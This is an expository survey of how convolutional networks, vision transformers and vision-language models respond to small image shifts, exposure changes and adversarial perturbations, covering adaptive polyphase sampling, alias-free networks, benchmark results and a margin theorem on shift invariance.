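Chaman and Dokmanić introduced adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), which lets a layer choose which positions to keep instead of always keeping the same ones. A stride of 2 divides a row into two sets of values, called *polyphase components*, one from the odd positions and one from the even positions. When the row moves by one place, the sets swap positions but keep their values. APS keeps the set with the larger norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values), so its choice depends on the values rather than their positions.

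In the row (0,3,1,0), the values at positions 1 and 3 are (0,1), and those at positions 2 and 4 are (3,0). A circular shift one place to the right gives (0,0,3,1), where the values at positions 1 and 3 are (0,3), and those at positions 2 and 4 are (0,1).

| Row | Positions 1 and 3 | Positions 2 and 4 | Fixed sampling keeps | APS keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,3,1,0) | (0,1), norm 1 | (3,0), norm 3 | (0,1), sum 1 | (3,0), sum 3 |
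| (0,0,3,1) | (0,3), norm 3 | (0,1), norm 1 | (0,3), sum 3 | (0,3), sum 3 |

The two APS outputs contain the same numbers in different positions. A ReLU with a bias of −2 turns them into (1,0) and (0,1), which still have equal sums, so APS avoids the problem with blurring. A two-dimensional map has four sets instead of two, and APS chooses one set for all channels together. It adds no trainable weights. Two sets can tie, but on ImageNet this affected at most 10 of 50,000 images.

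The table shows results for ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted images. In the first two numeric columns, the network uses circular padding and the shifts wrap around. In the last column, it uses zero padding and the test images are shifted crops of zero-padded images.

| Sampling | Accuracy | Consistency, circular | Consistency, crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stride | 92.0% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
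| Blur with 5 values | 94.3% | 98.2% | 95.1% |
| APS | 94.0% | 100% | 95.1% |
| APS and blur with 5 values | 94.5% | 100% | 96.3% |

The APS network reached 100% consistency before any training, which confirms that the invariance comes from its structure. On upside-down test images, which were unlike the training images, consistency stayed at 100% with APS but fell to 89.2% with blurring and 84.9% with augmentation. Accuracy on these images was below 50% for every version, so the APS network gave the same answer at every position but was often wrong.

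With ordinary padding and crops, however, APS alone was no more consistent than blurring alone in this network. Across the four networks that Chaman and Dokmanić tested this way, APS was between 92.5% and 96.3% consistent, with or without blurring.

Keeping the set with the largest norm is an arbitrary rule. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* replaces it with a learned rule that keeps the guarantee.

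Networks that produce an image need a further change. In the example above, APS reduces the two rows to (3,0) and (0,3). If the network later enlarges these by always writing to positions 1 and 3, it produces (3,0,0,0) and (0,0,3,0), so the output moves by two places when the input moves by one. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2021) introduces an enlarging step that restores exact equivariance. In tests on reconstructing medical scans, it did not reduce image quality.

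### Removing aliasing from the nonlinear steps

APS reorders existing values, so it can't handle a half-pixel shift, which produces new ones. Shifting (0,3,1,0) by half a pixel and averaging neighbours gives (0, 1.5, 2, 0.5). APS then keeps (0,2), which sums to 2, while the values it kept before the shift summed to 3. A continuously moving camera rarely shifts its image by a whole number of pixels.

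Michaeli and colleagues addressed these shifts in *Alias-Free Convnets* by removing aliasing from the nonlinear steps as well as from the strides. A ReLU bends sharply at zero, and a sharp bend contains arbitrarily high frequencies, so some aliasing remains however finely the network samples. A polynomial of degree 2 can at most double the highest frequency in its input. The network can make room for that increase in four steps:

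1. Resample the feature map on a finer grid. For degree 2, a grid 1.5 times as fine is enough.
2. Apply *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² to each value, with coefficients that the network learns for each channel.
3. Filter out the frequencies that the original grid can't represent.
4. Return to the original grid.

They applied this method to ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and put an ideal low-pass filter before each downsampling step. They also changed the normalisation to divide all the values in a layer by the same number, instead of using a different number at each position. The table gives ImageNet results for circular shifts. The last three columns count an image as correct only if the network labels it correctly after every shift on a grid.

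| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst case, whole pixels | Worst case, half pixels | Worst case, other fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% | 76.6% | 73.7% | 77.8% |
| With APS | 82.1% | 100% | 93.2% | 82.1% | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Alias-free | 81.0% | 100% | 100% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

APS is the better choice for whole-pixel shifts because it doesn't reduce accuracy, but it did worse than the unmodified network on the grid of other fractional shifts. The alias-free network has the same accuracy in every column, but it loses 1.1 points, mainly because of the new normalisation, and needs more computation.

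The intermediate versions of this network help separate the two sources of aliasing. With polynomials and ideal filters before downsampling, but no finer grid for the nonlinear steps, consistency for whole-pixel shifts was between 96.6% and 97.4%. Adding the finer grid raised it from 97.0% to 100%. The nonlinear steps therefore accounted for the roughly 3% of predictions that were still unstable after filtering at the strides.

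### Keeping every position

The simplest fix is to remove stride. Azulay and Weiss trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both were about 80% accurate, but only the one without subsampling was fully invariant to shifts, even for image sizes not used in training.

Removing the strides would require much more computation. Five layers with a stride of 2 reduce a map of 224 by 224 positions to one of 7 by 7. Without those strides, the last layers would have to process 50,176 positions instead of 49, or 1,024 times as many. The filters would also need gaps between their weights to cover the same part of the image as before. Chaman and Dokmanić consider this approach impractical for large networks.

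### The same repairs in a vision transformer

Cutting an image into patches is also a form of stride. With patches 16 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift in the image is a shift of one-sixteenth of a patch for the layers that follow.

In XCiT, the transformer that Michaeli and Soudry modified, a few convolutional layers with small strides replace the single step that cuts the image into patches. Its attention compares channels rather than patches, unlike that of a plain vision transformer. It compares two channels by multiplying them position by position and adding up the products. For the channels (0,1,2,0) and (0,3,1,0), the result is 3 + 2 = 5, and it remains 5 if both channels shift together. The network uses these results as weights for mixing channels. Since the same weights apply at every position, the output moves with the input.

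Michaeli and Soudry then filtered the strides and the nonlinear steps, as in the alias-free convolutional network, and removed the position embeddings. The table compares three versions of the larger network on ImageNet, again with circular shifts. The worst-case results cover shifts of up to 6 pixels in whole-pixel steps and up to 3 pixels in half-pixel steps.

| | XCiT | With APS | Alias-free |
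|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Consistency, whole pixels | 91.4% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Consistency, half pixels | 89.8% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| Worst case, whole pixels | 70.9% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Worst case, half pixels | 71.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |
| Training time | 69 hours | 98 hours | 487 hours |

Under the worst half-pixel shift, the alias-free version loses less than one point of accuracy and the APS version loses about three. Michaeli and Soudry attribute the alias-free version's long training time mainly to converting each feature map to frequencies and back, which graphics processors don't yet do efficiently. The comparison is slightly uneven because the two modified versions were trained on smaller batches of images to fit in memory.

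Consistency falls just short of 100% because Michaeli and Soudry kept a standard nonlinear function instead of using a polynomial. In the smaller network, polynomials raised whole-pixel consistency from 98.8% to 99.7% but lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%. The convolutional network had no comparable loss of accuracy, so exact invariance may be harder to combine with accuracy in some designs than in others.

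Built-in tolerance to shifts should help most when training data are scarce, but the results only partly support this. Michaeli and Soudry took the larger networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on three smaller datasets. The alias-free version was 0.2 to 0.4 points more accurate than the original. When they trained from scratch on those datasets, it was 0.7 to 1.9 points less accurate, and so was the smaller alias-free network. They used the ImageNet training settings throughout, so better settings might narrow the gap.

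### Circular shifts and moving cameras

The exact guarantees for APS and the alias-free networks hold for circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. Circular shifts let researchers separate the effect of stride from the effect of the border. When a camera moves sideways, part of the scene leaves the frame and new content enters. The two images then contain different values, so the equation for invariance doesn't apply.

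New content can affect more than the edge of the image. Suppose the row (0,3,1,0) moves one place to the left and a bright object with the value 4 enters on the right, giving (3,1,0,4). APS now compares (3,0), with a norm of 3, and (1,4), with a norm of about 4.1. It keeps the second set and discards the 3, which it kept before the shift, although the original object is still fully in view. Border differences also spread through convolutional layers, and Chaman and Dokmanić note that these differences can destroy invariance even in a network that never downsamples.

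The guarantee for fractional shifts also assumes that the second image is an ideal interpolation of the first. But a camera samples the scene again for the second image, and if the scene contains detail finer than the sensor's pixels, interpolating the first image won't reproduce the second.

Objects at different distances also move by different amounts. Azulay and Weiss extend their result on shiftable maps to images whose regions move separately, but only if all the input to a given response comes from one region. Units in deep layers often take input from most of the image, so they will rarely meet this condition.

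The repaired networks still do better under more realistic shifts, but by smaller margins. Michaeli and colleagues moved the crop window by up to 10 whole pixels in each direction and counted an image as correct only if the network classified every crop correctly. The alias-free convolutional network beat the unmodified one by 2.9 points and the APS version by 2. In a test with fractional shifts on a zero-padded background, it led by more than 4 points. Michaeli and Soudry also found that their transformer did better than the original XCiT and three other transformers, both with shifted crops and with fractional shifts that used simple interpolation.

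## Whether more data and larger models remove the brittleness

Architectures designed for exact shift invariance achieve it only for circular shifts, not for the shifts a moving camera produces. A simpler alternative is to train a larger network on more pictures. Gunasekar suggested that with very large datasets, robustness might come from the amount of data rather than the network's design. Researchers have since tested networks trained on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures.

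### Typical and untypical images

Azulay and Weiss gave an early reason for doubt. They found that a network is more sensitive to small shifts when an image is less like the training images. The share of labels that changed was near zero for typical images and approached 30% for untypical ones. This fits their finding that one-pixel shifts changed labels more often for shrunken photographs on a black square than for ordinary crops.

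Augmentation had a similar limit. It helped mainly within the range of changes applied to pictures during training.

If networks are brittle on images unlike their training data, a larger collection should help, because it contains more kinds of pictures and so leaves fewer test images unfamiliar. If that is enough to remove the brittleness, a network trained on a large part of the web should rarely change its label when the camera moves slightly.

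### Large pretrained networks under small camera movements

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested this with shifted crops of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The labelled object stays in view in every crop, so a changed prediction can't be due to a missing object.

Shifman and Weiss tested two networks trained at large scale. OpenCLIP learned to match pictures with captions, using 2 billion pairs from the web. DINOv2 learned from pictures alone. For comparison, they also tested the alias-free version of ConvNeXt-T, the smallest ConvNeXt, and ordinary networks trained on ImageNet.

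They also tested the networks' *representations*. A representation is the list of numbers (here 512 to 2,048) that a network computes before choosing a label, and other programs often reuse it. For each photograph, the researchers searched 1,300 images of the same class for the one with the most similar representation, then checked whether a shift changed which image they found.

| Network | Accuracy | Label changes, random 1-pixel shift | Label changes, worst 1-pixel shift | Label changes, worst shift up to 9 pixels | Nearest image changes, worst 1-pixel shift |
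|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 3.9% | 10.2% | 24.8% | 40.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 14.4% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% | 34.8% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% | 37.6% |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt-T | 74.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 12.3% | 10.2% |

The paper's headline figure, that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the representation of about 40% of images, comes from the last column. That test is strict because all 1,300 candidates show the same kind of object, and a tiny change can swap the order of two that are almost equally similar to the photograph. Labels are much more stable, but even DINOv2 changes its label for about one photograph in 15 under the worst one-pixel shift.

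ConvNeXt-L, trained only on ImageNet, had nearly the same accuracy as DINOv2 in this test, and slightly fewer of its labels changed. The extra data therefore gave DINOv2 no visible advantage in stability. OpenCLIP did worse than both, perhaps partly because the researchers labelled its images by comparing them with similar ones, whereas they trained a classifier on top of DINOv2.

Size did help within the ConvNeXt design, where going from ConvNeXt-T to the larger ConvNeXt-L nearly halved the label changes under the worst one-pixel shift. Removing aliasing from ConvNeXt-T reduced them by almost three quarters but lowered accuracy by 3.4 points in this test. At 9 pixels, the alias-free network led ConvNeXt-L by only about two points.

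The errors of DINOv2, a vision transformer, follow its grid of patches. As the crop moved sideways across a photograph of a black widow spider, the probability DINOv2 assigned to the correct label rose and fell at regular intervals. Shifman and Weiss attribute this pattern, which training had not removed, to the network's use of non-overlapping patches.

### Selecting a crop before the network sees the image

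Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that needs no retraining. Their method, called Robust Inference by Crop Selection, scores every possible crop of an image using only the pixels inside the crop, and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network.

If each two-pixel crop is scored by the sum of its pixels, the crop with the highest score in the row (1,0,3,2,0,1) is (3,2), with a score of 5. If the camera moves and a new pixel enters on the right, the row becomes (0,3,2,0,1,0), and (3,2) still has the highest score. The network receives the same numbers as before, so its answer can't change. Adaptive polyphase sampling uses the same idea inside a network.

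The highest-scoring crop doesn't have to be centred on the object, because the method only needs to pick the same crop each time. One version scores each crop by multiplying it by a fixed pattern of random numbers. The method fails when the chosen crop leaves the image or one with a higher score enters.

Counting crops shows how often this can happen. A crop 140 pixels wide can take 85 positions across an image 224 pixels wide. If the camera can move one pixel either way, 87 positions are in view at some point and 83 are always in view. The same counts apply vertically. If the highest-scoring crop is equally likely to be at any position that comes into view, the probability that it always stays in view is (83/87)², or 91%. For movements of up to 9 pixels, the probability is (67/103)², or 42%.

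These are lower bounds, because a network often gives the same label to two different crops. With DINOv2, the version that scores crops with a simple blob detector reduced label changes from 6.6% to 1.2% under the worst one-pixel shift, and from 15.8% to 10.6% under the worst shift of up to 9 pixels. Accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, even though the selected crop covers just 39% of the image. Like adaptive polyphase sampling, the method handles only whole-pixel shifts.

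### Questions about shifted pictures

A *vision-language model* takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. These models are often far larger than the classifiers above, and people use them for tasks with no fixed list of labels.

These models are harder to test because they can give different answers to the same picture. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many products use sampling, which means picking each token partly at random according to the model's probabilities. When an answer changes after a shift, the shift may therefore not be the cause.

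Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, turned sampling off and used questions with short answers, such as "yes" or "no". They shifted each picture sideways by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels in either direction, with wraparound. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, applied the same eight shifts to the pictures in multiple-choice questions. They avoided random choice by taking the answer option with the highest probability.

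The first seven rows of the table come from Rosenfeld and colleagues, who used the NaturalBench benchmark. They tested the two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on only 560 NaturalBench pictures. The last three rows come from Wani and colleagues, who used SEED-Bench.

| Model | Answers changed, per shift | Pictures with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% |
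| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.7% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.5% | 35.5% |

Padding or cropping the border had about the same effect as shifting. With Qwen3-VL-2B, which has 2 billion weights, it changed at least one answer for 16.9% of pictures. The seam that wraparound creates therefore probably doesn't explain the result for shifts.

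The models' preprocessing makes it hard to rank them. LLaVA-1.5, for example, shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, so a 4-pixel shift in a picture 1,024 pixels wide becomes only 1.3 pixels. That may account for some of its apparent stability.

The right-hand column depends on the number of shifts tested, since each picture was shifted eight times. If each shift had an independent 6% chance of changing the answer, the answer would change at least once for 39% of pictures. The figure for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 17%, so the changes were concentrated on certain pictures.

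The questions whose answers changed tended to be the difficult ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of all NaturalBench questions correctly, but 88% of those where its answer stayed the same under every visual change in the study. On SEED-Bench, shifts affected 31% of pictures with questions about counting or reading text, compared with 14% for questions about the overall scene. This resembles Azulay and Weiss's typicality result, but here brittleness varies with how well the model handles a question, which depends only partly on how common such pictures are in training.

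An input can be difficult even when two answers aren't nearly tied. In one of Rosenfeld and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when asked whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies, but "no" after a two-pixel shift. Across other small shifts, its probability for "yes" changed by large amounts instead of staying near one half.

Most of these changes don't show up in average accuracy. Of Qwen3-VL-2B's 27,944 answers, 694 went from right to wrong after shifts and 618 went from wrong to right. Its accuracy therefore fell by only 0.3 percentage points, although about 6% of its answers had changed.

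For the open models, these figures measure the effect of changing the picture, because the same input gives the same answer. For the closed models, the figures may also include random variation, because a company's servers can return slightly different results even with sampling off. Rosenfeld and colleagues report no test in which they sent the same unaltered picture to GPT-4o or Gemini several times. GPT-4o changed 8% of its answers whether the picture was shifted slightly, reduced in size by 10% or rotated by 30 degrees. Random variation would produce similar rates like these. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which ran without sampling, also stayed between 6% and 8% for all of these changes, so the similar rates don't show whether GPT-4o's changed answers were random.

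### Whether larger vision-language models are steadier

Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the larger Qwen2.5-VL model they tested was more stable than the smaller one. Wani and colleagues report that larger models were less stable in three other families. They summarize instability as the share of pictures for which at least one of several kinds of change, including shifts, rotations and added text, altered the answer.

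| Model | Accuracy | Pictures with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 67.1% |

Wani and colleagues conclude that robustness does not improve with size. The table supports this only in part, because the measure includes pictures on which the researchers had written "Answer is B" or a similar instruction. A larger model may change its answer more often on these pictures because it is better at reading and following text, which is a different weakness from sensitivity to shifts. The smallest LLaVA model looks most stable, but its accuracy is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It may look stable because it mostly ignores the picture,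 in which case moving the picture would rarely change its answer.

The clearest evidence on shifts alone comes from the Gemma models, where the share of affected pictures rose from 22.9% to 35.5% with size. But this evidence is uncertain, because Wani and colleagues list the smaller model's accuracy as 47%, while their counts of right and wrong answers imply 23%. The safest reading is that larger vision-language models have not become reliably steadier under shifts, and that nobody has shown that size makes them worse.

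Shifts had little effect on the models' internal activity. In Qwen3-VL-2B, a shift moved the representation of the answer by an average of 4% of the distance between the representations for two unrelated pictures. A movement this small can still change the answer if the model was close to choosing another one. Wani and colleagues suggest that larger models have sharper but more fragile boundaries between answers, though they didn't test this explanation directly.

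### Exposure changes and random variation

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, changed the brightness of pictures instead of their position. They made each picture about 1.4 to 1.6 times brighter, or darker by the same factor, as a different camera exposure might. This changes pixel values much more than adversarial attacks usually allow, but it was not designed to cause errors.

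The questions came from a physics benchmark that requires several steps of reasoning, which the models write out before answering. Each question was tested with up to 15 random exposure changes. The last column gives the share of questions whose final answer changed at least once.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
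| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

More accurate models changed their answers less often. When altering a picture changed an answer from Qwen or Gemma, the two open models, the new answer was correct only about 30% of the time.

These rates are far higher than in a small test by Wani and colleagues, where brightness changes altered at most 1.8% of answers to short questions. One reason is that 15 attempts per question give more opportunities for a change. Another is probably the length of the answers. In one example from Jung and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the same text for both versions of a picture until it chose "another" instead of "a", after which its reasoning led to different answers. Texts usually diverged where the model's two most likely tokens had similar probabilities. The probabilities were less than 0.3 apart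 at 93% of the points where texts diverged, compared with 12% of all other points.

Jung and colleagues ran the open models without sampling and repeated one complete experiment, in which all 1,040 outputs were identical to the first run. The changed answers from Qwen and Gemma are therefore a real effect of exposure. Jung and colleagues describe no such check for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

With 15 attempts per question, even slight randomness matters. If a model gave a different answer in 0.7% of runs purely by chance, and every question were equally affected, about 10% of questions would show at least one change. That would account for the whole GPT-5.5 figure. A rate of 1.6% would account for the Claude Opus 4.8 figure. A simple control, which is missing, would be to send each unaltered picture 15 more times and count how often the answer changes.

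Some indirect evidence suggests that the changes aren't purely random. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 41 questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B also changed its answer on 31 of them, compared with about 20 expected if the two models' changes were unrelated. But hard questions would produce this overlap even if the changes were random, because an unsure model is also more likely to vary between identical runs. The figures for the two closed models are therefore best treated as upper limits on the effect of exposure.

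Jung and colleagues also tried to repair the open models without retraining them. Their method finds directions in a model's internal activity associated with changed answers, and weakens them whenever the model's next-token prediction is uncertain. On the physics questions, it restored 64.5% of the answers that exposure had changed in Qwen3-VL-8B. It also changed 12.6% of the answers to unaltered pictures, so using it on every picture would introduce new instability.

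### Robust accuracy and its cost

Researchers can also use more data and larger networks against adversarial perturbations, in ordinary or adversarial training. The RobustBench leaderboard tracks the results of adversarial training, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared all 186 robust models on it with ordinary networks. The table gives averages in each category, including CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The last column compares each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

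| Images | Limit (epsilon) | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The best models do much better than these averages. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model reaches 75.3% robust accuracy at 8/255, with 93.6% clean accuracy. The most robust ImageNet model reaches 62.1% robust accuracy at 4/255. The two robust accuracies are not directly comparable, because the ImageNet limit is half as large and the task has 100 times as many classes.

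The loss in clean accuracy depends heavily on which ordinary models the robust ones are compared with. On ImageNet, the average loss is 8.5 points against ordinary models of similar design and 17.9 points against the best ordinary model. Part of the larger gap has nothing to do with robustness, because the best ordinary models have other designs and some were trained on huge additional datasets. Comparing similar designs is fairer, but about half of these comparisons use a related design because no figure exists for the exact one. They also don't match the training data, so where only the robust model had extra training images, the true loss is probably higher than the table shows.

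In these comparisons, robust models were usually less accurate than their ordinary counterparts, but two were more accurate, by 0.4 points each.

### Ordinary training on larger collections

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) examined 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Most had no adversarial training. The attacks were visible changes, such as overlaid coloured geometric patterns, pasted objects, noise and artistic renderings. The researchers did not compute them from each network's weights, so the results provide little evidence about tiny perturbations found by search.

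Their measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a network misclassifies after the change. Averaged over all kinds of attack, they fitted this line to the results, where *n* is the number of training images:

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(*n*)

The success rate falls by about 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in data. In a separate fit, it falls by 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in the number of weights. These fits don't separate the effect of data from the effect of size, because the networks with more data also tended to be larger (the correlation was 0.59).

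The choice of images mattered too. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models nearly matched it but used about 155 times as much training data. If SigLIP was trained on the collection of 22 billion images, DINOv2 had only about 140 million, far fewer than the "billions" that Shifman and Weiss mention. Their shift test is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of data quantity than it seems, and OpenCLIP, the less stable of their two large models, is the better example of training on a very large dataset.

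Large training collections don't prevent attacks with small pixel changes. When Wani and colleagues attacked a vision-language model with projected gradient descent at 8/255, more than 79% of the attacks succeeded, whether they allowed all pixel changes, only coarse ones or only fine ones.

### Comparisons with people

An accuracy of 100% is the wrong target if some altered images no longer show their original subject. This matters most for small images. Bartoldson and colleagues, as summarised by Zimmerli and colleagues, used large sets of synthetic images for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose with the size of both the network and the dataset, but was projected to level off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people. No model on the leaderboard is close to 90%.

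Today's best CIFAR-10 model is therefore about 15 points below the projected ceiling and 25 points below perfect accuracy. The 15-point gap is too large for unclear images to explain.

Zimmerli and colleagues asked six people to sort pictures into ten distinct categories while a visible geometric pattern covered the pictures at varying opacity. The participants saw 25 pictures at each of four levels, from no pattern to a strong one, and scored above 93% at every level. Several networks' accuracy fell sharply with even the weakest pattern, even though the researchers restricted them to the same ten categories.

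The comparison favours people somewhat, because the researchers chose a pattern that was especially effective against some of the networks. A ResNet-50 given extra training on such patterns did much better. In further tests, networks trained this way also did well on patterns of a different shape, but not on patterns in new colours. People needed no such training, which suggests that the networks had learned to ignore particular patterns rather than to recognise objects behind any pattern.

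### How fast the errors are falling

The line fitted by Zimmerli and colleagues predicts an attack success rate of 36% for a network trained on 1.2 million images and 23% for one trained on 22 billion. Extending the line to DINOv2's 10.3% would take about 200 trillion images, more than anyone has collected. Better data selection and larger networks can reach the same rate with far fewer images, as DINOv2 did.

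Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy less than it used to. Bunzel reports that the average clean accuracy of new robust models reached 93.2% on CIFAR-10 in 2023 and 77.4% on ImageNet in 2024. Those averages were still below the best ordinary models, by more than 6 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 13 on ImageNet. The leaderboard he used has no models from 2025 or 2026, so it doesn't show whether progress has continued at that pace.

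No comparable series exists for shifts. The available tests used different models, pictures and numbers of attempts, so ordering their results by date would not show a trend. The best evidence of improvement is that more accurate networks usually change their labels less often, as the ConvNeXt models did.

More data still seems to help when the design stays the same. Among CLIP networks of the same architecture, Zimmerli and colleagues found that those trained on larger datasets were almost always more robust to visible changes. Training can also cover changes for which nobody has an exact architectural solution, such as exposure and blur. But more data has not produced a network that keeps its answer after every small shift, and the remaining errors are concentrated on the pictures and questions that the network handles worst.

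## Whether convolution helps or hurts against adversarial perturbations

More data and larger networks reduce errors under both shifts and pixel attacks, but this doesn't show what convolution contributes. The proof of shift invariance doesn't cover pixel changes.

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that shift invariance can make a network easier to attack. They prove this for a problem with only two images and report supporting experiments on digits and photographs. Yet after adversarial training, convolutional networks are often at least as robust as transformers.

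### A white dot and a black dot

Suppose one class contains a single image, a white dot (pixel value +1) on a grey background (0), and the other contains a single image with a black dot (−1) in the same place. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the *d* pixels and labels the image "white" if the total is positive. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, the total for the white dot is its L2 distance from the boundary between the two labels. This distance, the *margin*, is the size of the smallest perturbation that can change the label.

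Without any constraint, the best classifier puts a weight of 1 on the dot's pixel and 0 everywhere else. The white dot then scores 1, so the margin is 1. An attacker has to turn the dot grey, which leaves a blank image that a person couldn't classify either.

A shift-invariant classifier must output "white" wherever the white dot is. With the dot at position *j*, the total is the weight *w*(*j*), so the smallest margin at any position is the smallest weight. The squares of the *d* weights add up to 1, so the smallest weight can't exceed 1/√*d*, and it reaches that value only if all the weights are equal. Black dots give the same totals with the sign reversed, so moving the threshold away from 0 doesn't help. The best shift-invariant linear classifier therefore uses only the mean brightness of the image, and its margin is 1/√*d*.

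| Image | Pixels | Margin, unconstrained | Margin, shift-invariant | Change to each pixel that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28 | 784 | 1 | 1/28, or 0.036 | 0.0013 |
| 224 by 224 | 50,176 | 1 | 1/224, or 0.0045 | 0.00002 |

To change the label, an attacker darkens every pixel by slightly more than 1/*d*. In the smaller image, the dot falls from 1 to about 0.9987 and the background from 0 to about −0.0013, which nobody would notice. (Singla and colleagues define the margin as the whole gap between the classes, so their values, 2 and 2/√*d*, are twice as large.)

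They proved that, for any two sets of images, a linear classifier that gives the same label to every circular shift of an image can separate the sets only when every image in one is brighter on average than every image in the other. This is because averaging the classifier's weighted sum over all shifts of an image has the same effect as replacing each weight with the average weight.

Such a classifier couldn't reliably tell photographs of otters from photographs of gibbons, because neither animal is consistently brighter. A convolutional network that can tell them apart must be nonlinear, so the theorem doesn't limit its margin.

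### From linear classifiers to networks

Singla and colleagues extend the result to networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width. The outcome of training these networks has an exact formula based on the *neural tangent kernel*, a function that compares pairs of images. If the two training images are *x* and −*x*, the dense network's output for a new image *z* is *z* · *x* divided by *x* · *x*. The output of a convolutional network with global average pooling is proportional to the sum of the pixels in *z*. Both formulas are linear in *z*, so the margins for the two dots are again 1 and 1/√*d*.

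This second theorem assumes only two training images, one the negative of the other, and a network without biases. When Singla and colleagues trained ordinary finite-width networks on the two dots, the margins were about the same, even though these networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

A small example shows why the assumption about biases matters. Suppose a convolutional network has two one-pixel filters, which compute ReLU(*x* − 0.5) and ReLU(−*x* − 0.5) at every position. The network sums each feature map and outputs "white" if the first sum is larger. For a white dot anywhere in the image, the sums are 0.5 and 0. An attacker must lower the dot to 0.5 to make the sums equal, so the margin is 0.5 for an image of any size. Without the two biases, the difference between the sums is the sum of all the pixels, which is the fragile brightness rule again.

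Shift invariance therefore doesn't require a tiny margin. The two-dot problem has a solution that is both shift invariant and fairly robust, but ordinary training didn't find it.

### Tests on digits and photographs

Singla and colleagues compared dense networks with exactly shift-invariant convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The convolutional networks had one convolutional layer with a stride of 1, circular padding and global average pooling. The dense networks had one to three hidden layers and a shift consistency of only 16% to 21%. Both kinds had similar accuracy on unaltered images, but the dense networks were more accurate under both L2 and L-infinity attacks, especially when the attacks allowed larger perturbations. The paper plots the robust accuracies as curves and doesn't list the values.

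Another experiment varied the degree of invariance within one design. Each network had 1,000 filters of 28 by 28 pixels, the same size as an MNIST image. Without padding, a filter fits in only one position, so the layer is dense. Circular padding lets the filter slide to more positions.

| Circular padding, in pixels | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift consistency | 18.1% | 18.1% | 15.1% | 21.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% | 71.5% | 97.8% |

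The networks with more padding were less robust. This is the best evidence in the paper, because all the networks have the same depth and number of weights.

The comparisons on more realistic images are less controlled. On SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, ResNets were far more accurate than dense networks on unaltered images but less accurate under strong attacks. The table gives shift consistency for the other comparisons, and in each row the networks with lower shift consistency were more robust.

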